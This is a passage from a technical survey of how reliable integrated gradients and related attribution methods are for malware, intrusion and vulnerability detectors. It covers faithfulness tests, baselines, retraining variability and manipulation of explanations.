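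- Keep the top-ranked features and randomise the rest. The prediction should stay the same.
- Copy the top-ranked features into a sample from another class. The prediction should change to the original class.
- Randomise the top-ranked features and keep the rest. The prediction should change.

Random values reduce the risk that the test repeats the comparison with the baseline, although they can still produce impossible combinations of features. Shreekumar and colleagues present these results as curves, without summary figures for integrated gradients. They state that XSEC consistently beats LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient and two other types of network, but they don't include integrated gradients in that list. In the third test, the closest to the one by Warnecke and colleagues, occlusion did best, as expected, because it ranks features by changing them and measuring the effect.

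The comparison also involves different networks, because XSEC explains its own predictions, while methods such as LIME and integrated gradients explain those of a separate classifier. XSEC selects the same groups of features for every input, so it may ignore some features, and randomising those can't change its prediction. A good result in the first test may therefore reflect the design of the network more than the quality of the explanation.

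In the paper, integrated gradients scored between 0.877 and 0.904 for sparsity, higher than the plain gradient on all five datasets (0.726 to 0.859) and higher than XSEC on four. It took 10.9 seconds to explain the PDF test files one at a time, or about 5 milliseconds per document, while XSEC took 3.4 seconds and the plain gradient took 0.7. Across the datasets, integrated gradients took about 6 to 19 times as long as the plain gradient.

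*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports "sanity checks" on Android malware for LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that express explanations as rules, Anchor and LORE. It covers only methods that work with any classifier, because most malware analysis at the time still relied on conventional machine learning. These methods often contradicted one another, but that isn't evidence about integrated gradients or other gradient-based explanations, which the paper didn't test.

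### Removing words from phishing emails

The detectors in these studies are small, and most of them read tables of features. Language models raise further difficulties for removal tests. Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, trained DistilBERT, a compact Transformer, on a public collection of about 18,650 emails. He compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients by removing selected tokens and by adding spelling noise. The comparison is qualitative and centres on an example email, so it has no measurements comparable to the areas reported for VulDeePecker. The finished system bases its plain-language warnings on LIME's highest-ranked tokens, not on integrated gradients.

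DistilBERT splits rare words into fragments, and removing one fragment can leave a different word behind. It also encodes each token's position, so deleting a token shifts all the later ones and may change the score even if the deleted token was irrelevant. Replacing the token with a neutral one keeps the positions intact, but the tester must then decide what counts as neutral, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. Sajad U P's detector may be less affected by these changes than most, because he added random spelling errors to 30% of the training emails.

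## Comparison with what experts know about files, code and traffic

A malware analyst knows that a program's code can carry out an attack and that the filler between its sections normally does nothing. If integrated gradients assigns most of the attribution to the filler, the explanation may be unfaithful, in which case another baseline, path or method is needed. Alternatively, the explanation may be faithful, but the network may have learned an artifact, a pattern that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. In that case, the model needs better training data.

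An expert can't tell from the attributions alone whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Take the earlier detector x₃ + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₂), where x₃ now records a suspicious call and x₁ and x₂ record two harmless permissions. Its score for any real app is x₃, but integrated gradients gives (2, −2, 1) for an app with all three features. Another detector computes x₁ and gets (1, 0, 0) for the same app. An expert would object to both explanations because they rank a harmless permission first. Removing that permission from the app leaves the first detector's score at 1, which shows that the explanation is at fault, but lowers the second detector's score from 1 to 0, which shows that the model is.

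Agreement with an expert doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. A method that always credited the suspicious call would look sensible for both detectors, but it would hide the flaw in the one that uses only x₁.

### Headers and code in Windows programs

A Windows program begins with a DOS header, kept for compatibility with MS-DOS. Windows uses only two of its fields, a two-letter marker and a pointer to the main headers. These are the COFF header, which holds general metadata, and the optional header, which Windows uses to load the program. The sections follow, and the one named .text usually holds the code. Compilers leave gaps between sections for alignment, and a file can also have extra bytes appended after the last section.

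Demetrio and colleagues explained MalConv's output for malware and summed the signed attributions in each region of the file. The COFF and optional headers outweighed the other regions, although .text also had a large effect. In the introduction, they write that MalConv almost ignores the data and text sections, which overstates this result.

Perasso and colleagues studied 420 files. Half were malware, with 30 files from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers. The other half came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The study explained two classifiers, MalConv and BBDNN, using the share of squared attributions in each region of a file. BBDNN is the deeper network and reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. The last column below is the remainder, assuming that the regions don't overlap.

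| Detector and files | DOS header | Gaps | Code | Appended bytes | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 |
| MalConv, malware | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 |
| BBDNN, benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 |
| BBDNN, malware | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 |

Code has the largest share in every row, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about headers. The choice of regions explains only part of the difference. Perasso and colleagues counted the COFF and optional headers under "everything else", which accounts for about a third of the total for malware. Even if these headers received all of that third, code would still have a larger share.

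The aggregation rule could explain the rest. Suppose 20,000 bytes of code have attributions of 0.002 each, half of them positive and half negative, while 100 header bytes have attributions of 0.005 each. The signed sums are 0 for the code and 0.5 for the header, so the header accounts for the whole total. The sums of squares are 0.08 and 0.0025, so the code accounts for 97%. Both summaries are correct, because the code contains evidence in both directions that cancels out, and the header determines the score.

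Large regions also tend to get large sums of squares. If every byte had the same attribution and code made up 54% of the input, the code's share would be 0.54. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge the effect of size but don't report how much of each input is code, so a share of 0.51 to 0.54 doesn't show that MalConv gives code extra weight. The DOS header's share of 5% to 7% is stronger evidence because it is far out of proportion to the header's size, even counting the short DOS program that follows it. The header has 64 bytes, or 0.006% of a one-megabyte input.

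Demetrio and colleagues looked at malware, while half of the 2025 files are benign programs from Microsoft. The larger share for gaps in benign files may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its programs. Perasso and colleagues also counted the first executable section as code, because malware often renames or removes .text. In a packed program, that section may hold the unpacking routine rather than the malicious code.

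### Whether credit for a header reveals an artifact

Nonzero attribution in the DOS header, the gaps or the appended bytes is not enough to confirm a spurious correlation, though Perasso and colleagues treat it as confirmation. Most of the DOS header is the same in every Windows program, as Demetrio and colleagues point out, and a constant can't correlate with the label.

A feature that every program shares can still get credit if the baseline is an empty file, as it was in both studies. In the earlier detector x₁x₂, let x₁ record a standard DOS header and x₂ malicious code. Every real program has the header, so only the code separates malware from benign files. Yet the header gets half the credit when the baseline is an empty file, and none when it is a benign program. The header's attribution may therefore come from the empty baseline, even if the explanation and the model have no fault.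 A benign baseline would be a practical way to check this, because the DOS header is always at the start of the file and its bytes line up between programs.

The result for the gaps also depends on the baseline. The gaps usually contain zero-valued bytes, so their share of the attribution would vanish if the baseline were a file made up only of such bytes.

The zero for appended bytes may result from truncation. Most of the 420 files are longer than the one megabyte that MalConv reads, and BBDNN reads far less, so many of the bytes appended at the end of files never reached the networks. If a shorter file has nothing appended, its last section is followed only by padding, which matches the baseline and also gets zero. Perasso and colleagues mention the length problem but don't report how many files had appended bytes within the input. MalConv can be sensitive to appended bytes despite the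 zero, since Demetrio and colleagues cite attacks that fooled it by adding them.

Perasso and colleagues condense each network's results into one score, the share for code minus the shares for the DOS header, the gaps and the appended bytes. The published scores don't quite follow from the table:

- *MalConv* gets 0.2328 for benign files and 0.3495 for malware. The two groups are equally large, so the score should be 0.291, but the paper gives 0.294.
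- *BBDNN* gets 0.0492 and 0.4139, for an average of 0.232, but the paper gives 0.250.

Rounding can't explain these gaps, and no single weighting of benign files and malware reproduces both published scores. The errors don't change which network scores higher. A bigger problem is that the average doesn't show how little BBDNN's code share exceeds the others for benign files. The score also leaves out "everything else", so a network could get 0.3 by giving 30% to the code and 70% to the unmeasured headers.

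### What a change of verdict proves

Demetrio and colleagues also altered bytes in the DOS headers of malicious files, after which MalConv classified 52 of 60 samples as benign. These changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so they shouldn't change the verdict. The result is direct evidence of a bad model and doesn't depend on any explanation method.

The test doesn't prove that the attribution ranking was right, because the ranking put the COFF and optional headers first and the test changed only the DOS header. Demetrio and colleagues didn't report the effect of changing the same number of bytes elsewhere, so the network may be just as sensitive in other regions. They also chose the new values to lower the score, and such values may never occur in ordinary files. An attribution describes what the existing bytes contributed relative to the baseline, and it doesn't reliably predict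 how the network responds to different bytes, which is what the test measured.

### Rules that network traffic must follow

Experts often know which inputs are possible even when they don't know which features should matter. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, used such knowledge to test explanations of intrusion detectors. Their rules are of four kinds:

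- *Allowed values*: a flow has exactly one protocol, and its duration can't be negative.
- *Order*: the largest packet is at least as long as the average packet, which is at least as long as the smallest.
- *Protocol conditions*: flags that belong to the TCP protocol are zero in other traffic.
- *Derived fields*: the range of packet lengths equals the largest minus the smallest.

The rules about packet lengths are linear, so every point on a straight path satisfies them if both ends do. But the midpoint between a UDP flow and a TCP flow isn't a valid flow, because its protocol field is half UDP and half TCP. A baseline of zeros isn't valid either, because it has no protocol.

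El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two detectors get the same explanation if it uses only valid inputs and both return the same information on those inputs. For integrated gradients, this information includes the gradients, so equal scores aren't enough. For example, a detector that always returns 0 and one that returns v give the same score whenever v is 0, but their gradients with respect to v differ.

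They then compared standard and protocol-aware versions of four explanation methods on four public collections of network traffic: NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and two from the CIC-IDS series. The detectors were a fully connected network and two types of tree ensemble, but integrated gradients ran only on the network. Its standard version used a baseline of zeros and a straight path. The protocol-aware version works as follows:

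1. Use a training record with a score close to the decision threshold as the baseline.
2. Move the continuous features to their input values in a straight line while the discrete fields keep their baseline values, and integrate the gradients.
3. Switch the discrete fields one group at a time, and credit each group with the resulting change in score.

The contributions still add up to F(x) − F(x′), but this path can also break the protocol conditions. If the baseline is a UDP flow and the input is a TCP flow, the TCP flag counts rise while the protocol is still UDP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't guarantee a valid path.

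To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with their average values and correlated attribution size with the drop in the true class's score. Averaged over the four datasets, the correlation fell in the protocol-aware version from 0.57 to 0.43 for integrated gradients and from 0.28 to −0.07 for LIME. It barely changed for SHAP (0.63 to 0.62) and rose slightly for DeepLIFT (0.51 to 0.54). All four methods were applied to the same type of network.

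The baseline and the path changed together, so the study doesn't show which change caused the fall. DeepLIFT's protocol-aware version made only the same baseline change, and its correlation rose. This suggests that the new path caused the fall, though the two methods could also react differently to the same baseline.

The order of the steps is one possible reason. In a product of two features, the one that moves last receives all the attribution, as shown earlier, and here the discrete features always move last. Removing either feature would lower the score by the same amount, so the straight path's equal attributions match these drops better.

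The faithfulness test has the same weakness that the study was meant to correct. It replaces features with their averages, and the average of a protocol indicator is a fraction, such as 0.8 for TCP, which makes the input invalid. A detector's response to invalid inputs is a poor guide to how it handles real traffic. The lower correlation is therefore weak evidence that protocol-aware explanations are less faithful. The study also doesn't show that they are more faithful, since it didn't count how often either version, or the test itself, used invalid inputs. It doesn't report the variation between runs.

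The protocol-aware version also did better when El-Mahmoud and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked features and trained new classifiers on the rest. With standard integrated gradients, they removed 88.5% of the features, with a median drop in F1 of 2.25 percentage points. With the protocol-aware version, they removed 90.5%, with a drop of 0.89 points. This shows that the remaining features were useful, but a new classifier may not use them in the same way as the one being explained.

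On one dataset, they also compared the rankings with sets of six to eight features that should reveal each type of attack. Protocol-aware integrated gradients had the best result for two forms of denial of service, which floods a server with requests, and for an infiltration. For these three attacks, its top 15 features included between 46% and 50% of the expected ones, well above the 19% that 15 random features would include on average if there were about 80 in total. The study doesn't list the features in the expected sets, so nobody can check whether the explanation, the detector or the sets themselves are responsible for the missing half.

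### What analysts look for in an alert

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) takes its expected features from working analysts. The data were 60 days of alerts at Tallinn University of Technology in early 2022, which people had labelled important or irrelevant. A recurrent network trained on a balanced sample classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly.

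The university's security team named five features that determine an alert's importance:

- the number of times per day that the detection rule behind the alert matches
- the rule's ID
- how common that ID is in similar alerts
- how similar the alert is to others overall
- whether a clustering algorithm marks the alert as an outlier

The study compared each method's top features with this list for 2,000 test alerts. It also measured faithfulness by replacing random sets of features and correlating the drop in the network's output with the sum of the replaced features' attributions.

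| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Share of the analysts' features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 0.675 |
| LIME | 0.421 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.474 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.176 | 0.341 |

Integrated gradients recovered 1.7 of the five features on average. That is better than chance, since five features picked at random from about 40 would include 0.6 of them on average. But it doesn't support the study's claim that the analysts and the explanation methods align strongly.

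In this case, the low score for integrated gradients probably reflects a bad explanation. All four methods explained the same network, so a badly trained network can't by itself account for the gap between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also did worst on both measures, recovering the fewest expected features and matching the network's responses least well.

The baseline, which the study doesn't state, may have contributed to integrated gradients' poor result. In an example explained with LIME, the feature for how common the rule's ID is had a very low value, which counted as evidence that the alert was important. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, such a value would be close to a baseline of zeros and get almost no attribution. But DeepLIFT would have the same problem with that baseline, and it did best. The methods may have used different baselines, or integrated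 gradients may have done poorly for another reason.

The result doesn't carry over to other detectors. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested the standard versions of both methods, integrated gradients had a higher faithfulness correlation than DeepLIFT (0.57 against 0.51). The two studies used different networks, data and replacement rules, so the ranking of the methods may depend on any of these.

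The analysts' list is also an imperfect standard because it is the same for every alert. If an alert was important because of an unusual web address, a correct explanation would highlight the address and score lower for it. The list is still a reasonable guide to what the network learned, since the network learned from labels that people gave the alerts.

A third measure in the study, the share of the total attribution that falls on the listed features, is unreliable because it divides by a sum of signed values, which can be close to zero. If the listed features add up to 0.50 and the others to −0.49, the share is 0.50/0.01 = 50. This probably explains why DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 25.

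### Vulnerable lines of code

Source code allows a more specific check, because a patch shows which lines a programmer had to change. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used patches to test explanations of seven vulnerability detectors. Its ten explainers did not include integrated gradients. The closest were gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT, so the results apply to integrated gradients only by analogy.

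The code came from SARD, a public collection of test programs, and from the Fan dataset, which contains vulnerabilities in real software. Cheng and colleagues generated explanations only for vulnerable code that the detectors had correctly flagged. They checked these explanations against triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, and fixing lines, which a patch changes. Only SARD had labels for triggering lines.

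The table shows their results for VulDeePecker, using the seven highest-ranked tokens. "Score drop" is the fall in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after changing these tokens, and "coverage" is the share of tokens in the fixing lines that are among the seven. The last row gives the highest possible coverage, which is limited because seven tokens can't cover several long lines.

| Method | Score drop, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Score drop, Fan | Coverage, Fan |
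|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest possible | – | 0.83 | – | 0.23 |

On real software, changing the tokens that gradient times input ranked highest lowered the score by 0.27, compared with 0.01 for random tokens, so the method found tokens that matter to the detector. But these tokens covered no more of the lines changed by the fix than random tokens did, which suggests that the detector relies on something other than the repaired code.

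The evidence isn't conclusive, because changing tokens can damage the input in other ways and the ground truth contains errors. Patches often include unrelated edits, and Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier review that found wrong labels in the Fan dataset.

Triggering lines can also be identical in vulnerable and safe code. In one SARD example, a program copies 99 characters out of a buffer that holds only 50. The copy instruction is the triggering line, but the patch leaves it unchanged and enlarges the buffer to 100. To tell the two versions apart, a detector must use the lines that set the buffer's size. A faithful explanation could therefore rank the copy instruction low, even though an expert would point to it first.

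Cheng and colleagues also describe failures on two known flaws in the open-source tools tcpdump and curl. The curl code subtracted a length without adding 1, and the patch changed only that line. The detector Reveal flagged both functions, but none of five explainers highlighted the patched line. The explainers may have missed the reason for the verdict, or the detector may have flagged the functions for another reason, and this result alone can't distinguish the two.

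### Testing the model separately

To test the detectors themselves, Cheng and colleagues repaired some of the vulnerable code by hand and ran the detectors again. A detector that had learned to recognize the flaw should flag a new repair about as rarely as the original patch. The detectors still flagged a significant portion of the hand-repaired code but raised fewer false alarms on the original patches. This is evidence, independent of any explanation method, that the models are bad.

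They also counted the verdict-reversing changes that touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line, and found some for every detector. They identified an irrelevant text feature that could cause false alarms. These results support the suspicion that the poor coverage comes partly from the detectors, and are consistent with Warnecke and colleagues' finding that explanations for VulDeePecker often highlight punctuation.

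Another approach is to change the training data and check whether the explanations change too. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, did this for packing, which is common in malware but also has legitimate uses. They trained malware classifiers on six samples of 8,792 Windows programs. All the malware was packed, while the packed share of the benign files rose from 0% in the first sample to 100% in the last. Packing alone was therefore enough to separate the classes in the first sample, but the presence of packing carried no information in the last, where every program was packed.

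The researchers used their own tool, TRUSTEE, rather than integrated gradients. It trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier and ranks features by their importance in the tree. The researchers then inspected the files by hand to decide what each top feature represented. Between 85% and 90% of the features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text, and less than 15% reflected malicious behaviour.

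The design makes it easy to create a model with a known fault, but the feature counts still depend on whether the decision tree imitates the classifier faithfully. One could avoid using the tree by training a classifier on the first sample and testing it on packed benign programs. A high rate of false alarms would show that the classifier relies on packing.

The same experiment would help separate the two failures for integrated gradients. If a MalConv trained on the first sample wrongly flags packed benign files, its attributions should highlight traces of packing. After retraining on balanced data, both the false alarms and the attributions to those traces should decrease. If the false alarms disappear but the traces keep their high attributions, the explanation is most likely at fault. The test should then use a packed benign program as a second baseline alongside an empty file, since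 an empty file can lead the method to attribute importance to features that every program shares.

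## Stability under small changes, retraining and manipulation

The packing experiment would compare a detector's attributions before and after a change in the training data. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing how much retraining alone would change the attributions. Users might also hope that attributions stay stable across repeated runs on the same input, under small changes to the input, and under deliberate attempts to mislead whoever reads the explanation.

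Integrated gradients guarantees stability only for repeated runs. With a fixed network, input, baseline and number of steps, the calculation uses no random numbers, which is why Warnecke and colleagues gave it a perfect repeatability score. If the baselines are drawn at random, repeated runs can give different attributions.

### Retraining the detector

Implementation invariance doesn't guarantee that attributions stay the same after retraining, because it applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function, and two training runs almost never produce such networks. Suppose every malicious app in the training data makes two suspicious calls, x₁ and x₂, and no benign app makes either. One run might produce a detector that computes x₁ and another run a detector that computes x₂. Both detectors are perfectly accurate on this data, and their scores match for every app in it. With a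 baseline of zeros, the attributions for a malicious app are (1, 0) for the first detector and (0, 1) for the second. Each attribution is faithful to its detector. The difference doesn't violate the axiom, because the detectors would give different scores to an app that makes only one of the calls.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), he trained a small network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving "a different picture". A later review, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), reports that such models often produce conflicting attributions.

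Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested which source of randomness matters most. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two collections of small images. Within a pool, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each pair that predicted the same class for an input, they computed

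overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

for integrated gradients, the plain gradient, occlusion and LRP. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap. On the images, the sources of randomness differed less.

An overlap means little without the value of k, because two random rankings share on average 5% of their top 5% and 25% of their top 25%. One of the tabular datasets has only 21 features, so its top 5% is a single feature and the overlap is either 0 or 1. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, likewise found that the choice of metric and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance) both affect how well explanations appear to agree.

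None of these datasets concerns security. The closest security results come from Warnecke and colleagues, who used LRP to compare two detectors with their substitutes and found overlaps of 55% and 70% in the top ten features. Ordinary retraining might give a lower overlap because a retrained network, unlike a substitute, doesn't learn from its predecessor's predictions.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows that explanations can also depend on the comparison group. The detectors are language models that flag unusual workdays in simulated activity logs, and the explanations identify patterns inside the model rather than input features. In an exploratory analysis, changing the comparison group of workers replaced much of the explanation. The five patterns originally selected were active on only 14 of 73 new days with misuse,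 and those 14 days came from two workers. A team that retrains on fresh data and draws its baselines from that data would face both problems at once.

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation reproducible, but the choice of seed remains arbitrary. A better option is to train several networks and average their attributions. By linearity, the average is exactly the integrated gradients result for a detector that averages the networks' outputs. In the example with two calls, the average is (½, ½), which correctly indicates that both calls separate the classes. The average does not explain any single network, so a team that wants to explain its deployed detector this way has to deploy the whole group.

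### Why a gradient can turn while the score stays the same

Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. A short move along this surface leaves the score unchanged but can change the gradient's direction a lot if the surface bends sharply. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient hardly changes.

For F = √(x₁² + x₂²), inputs with equal scores lie on circles. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by about 6 degrees, while the same move along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by about 57 degrees. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so the smaller circle is ten times as curved.

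Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a general version for networks with smooth units:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, n is the plain gradient rescaled to length 1, d is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and λ is the surface's largest curvature in that neighbourhood. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound sets no limit there.

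Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a large number of features makes the problem worse. If the score is g(w·x) and 10,000 features have equal weights of 0.01, shifting each feature by 0.01 moves the weighted sum by 1. Where g is curved, this can greatly change the size of the gradient. In this model, every feature's gradient changes by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same. Rankings change only in networks whose units respond differently to the shift.

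Averaging gradients along a path sometimes prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the attributions. Suppose a detector's score is max(x₁, x₂ + 0.5). At the inputs (1, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.50), the score is 1, but the plain gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives about (0.02, 0.48) and (0, 0.50). These attributions barely differ because x₂ determines the score along nearly the whole path in both cases.

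Without the constant 0.5, averaging gradients along the path doesn't prevent abrupt changes in attribution. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both score 1, but the attributions switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because the feature that is larger at the input is larger along the entire path. MalConv's pooling step also takes maxima, so a small change to a file could shift attribution between two windows with nearly equal activations.

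Researchers disagree about whether such a switch is a fault of the explanation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) warns that a single attribution can be too brittle to give real understanding, and that people who want to apply an explanation to nearby inputs need it to be stable. Ghorbani and colleagues in effect argue that the method correctly describes the network at both inputs and that the network itself is fragile. Which view matters depends on the use, because an analyst who wants to apply one explanation to the next variant of the same malware needs stability, while a developer looking for faults in the network should want to see the switch.

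### Early experiments on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. Randomly shifting every pixel value up or down by 8 didn't change the predicted class, but for all three methods, less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed the same. This overlap figure overstates the change a person would notice, because it counts only exact pixel matches and the overall shape of the maps changed little.

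Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. In one example, the highlighted region moved from a truck to a cloud above it, although the photograph looked the same and the network still classified it as a truck. Integrated gradients was vulnerable too, although it was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that someone can choose what a false explanation looks like. They altered photographs almost invisibly so that the attributions closely resembled those of an unrelated image. For example, a photograph of a dog could be given attributions like those of a cat photograph. In tests on 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, the classification never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001. A manipulated explanation therefore can't be detected by checking that the prediction has stayed the same.

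As a defence, they compute the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, in which

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

replaces each ReLU. The curvature of this function is never more than β/4, so a smaller β means a smoother network. With β around 1, the explanations of manipulated images returned to something close to the originals for all the methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed copy too, but with considerably less success.

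The smoothed copy is a different function from the detector. With β = 1, softplus gives 0.69 at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0. Integrated gradients attributions computed on the copy therefore add up to the copy's change in score, and a user should check how close that is to the detector's change in score.

### Smoother networks through training

Another approach is to train the network itself to be smoother. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, first derive how much integrated gradients can change for a single unit H(w·x) when the input moves from x to z:

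change in attributions ≤ (S‖w‖ + ½C‖w‖² × ‖x − x′‖) × ‖z − x‖

S is the steepest slope of H, C is its largest curvature, and x′ is the baseline. The factor ½ appears because a point at fraction α of the path moves only α times as far as the input does, and α averages ½ over the path. The guarantee also weakens as the input gets farther from the baseline, because the bound grows with that distance.

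They then compared three ways of training image classifiers. Adversarial training uses images altered to increase the network's error, so that the network learns to resist such changes. The third version adds a block that blurs the responses inside the network. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the relative output stability of integrated gradients, which compares changes in the explanation with changes in the network's output.

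| Images | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: with blurring | Instability: ordinary | Instability: adversarial | Instability: with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the attributions more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, but it worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. This measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, and lower values are better. Adversarial training makes the output change less, which may partly explain the worse scores, since the ratio can rise even if the explanation changes no more than before.

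Blurring recovered about a third of the loss on the clothing images. The differences on the other two datasets are small, and a second table in the paper gives slightly different values for the blurred networks on those datasets (4.16 and 5.59). The benefit depends on the filter, since replacing the Gaussian blur with a mean or median filter raised the instability on the clothing images to 10.18 and 11.94, worse than adversarial training alone.

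Accuracy falls by 10 to 30 percentage points, which would be hard to accept in a malware detector. Blurring is also unsuited to a list of permissions, because neighbouring entries are unrelated.

### Manipulating the model

The owner of a detector can also mislead users without altering any files. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's slopes in directions leading away from realistic data can be set to any values without changing its outputs on that data. For example, in the earlier detector x₃ + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₂), the two features that never affect a real app's score get the largest attributions.

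Integrated gradients is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because most points on its path are off-distribution. A buyer who suspects manipulation can run the detector on real files with and without the feature in question, since those scores don't depend on how the detector behaves at the points between the files.

### What changes for programs

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a permission request is binary, so the smallest possible change is a full step from 0 to 1. Curvature bounds reveal little about steps that large. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest making inputs discrete as a defence, because this prevents thousands of tiny changes from adding up. Security features are often discrete already, but a single step can still alter an explanation considerably. For example, the detector 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) gives an app a score of 1 whether it makes only the first suspicious call or both.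 The attributions are (1, 0) in the first case and (½, ½) in the second.

A program's features also have to work together. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* that removing a feature can easily break the program, while adding one is usually safer. There is also no general way to turn an altered list of features back into a working app, so an attack that succeeds on the list may be impossible in practice. Attackers can still change some parts of a program, as the header changes that fooled MalConv showed. Melis and colleagues mention one countermeasure, ignoring features extracted from code that never runs.

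There is little direct evidence on security models. Warnecke and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers did not yet understand well how robust explanation methods are to manipulated inputs. Fan and colleagues measured stability and robustness on five collections of Android malware, but not for gradient-based methods. A convincing demonstration of manipulation would need a modified program that still works, gets the same verdict and has misleading attributions. The experiments on photographs don't show that such programs are easy to make.

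### Even attributions and robust Android detectors

Melis and colleagues studied the robustness of the detector rather than that of its explanation. An attacker who wants malware to pass as benign can usually change only a few features, so a detector that relies equally on many features should be harder to fool. Its attributions should also be more evenly spread.

They measured evenness in two ways. Let F(k) be the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the k highest-ranked features, out of m. Then

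E₁ = (2/(m − 1)) × [m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m))]

E₂ = (average absolute attribution) / (largest absolute attribution)

E₁ and E₂ are both 1 if all attributions are equal in size. If only one feature has a nonzero attribution, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1/m. For attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so E₁ = (2/3) × (4 − 3) ≈ 0.67 and E₂ = 2.5/4 ≈ 0.63.

The study used two collections of Android apps: Drebin, from 2010–2012, with 5,615 malicious samples, and Tesseract, from 2014–2016, with 12,735. It trained five classifiers on more than a million yes-or-no features. Four were linear: logistic regression, ridge regression, a support vector machine (SVM), and Sec-SVM, which limits the size of every weight so that no feature can dominate. The fifth, SVM-RBF, was non-linear. The study simulated an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can add features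 but not remove them. Each app's robustness score was computed from the classifier's loss as the number of added features grows.

The table shows the rank correlation between E₁ and this robustness score. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros.

| Classifier | Drebin: plain gradient | Drebin: gradient times input | Drebin: integrated gradients | Tesseract: plain gradient | Tesseract: gradient times input | Tesseract: integrated gradients |
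|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | – | 0.47 | 0.47 | – | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | – | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | – | 0.84 | 0.84 | – | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

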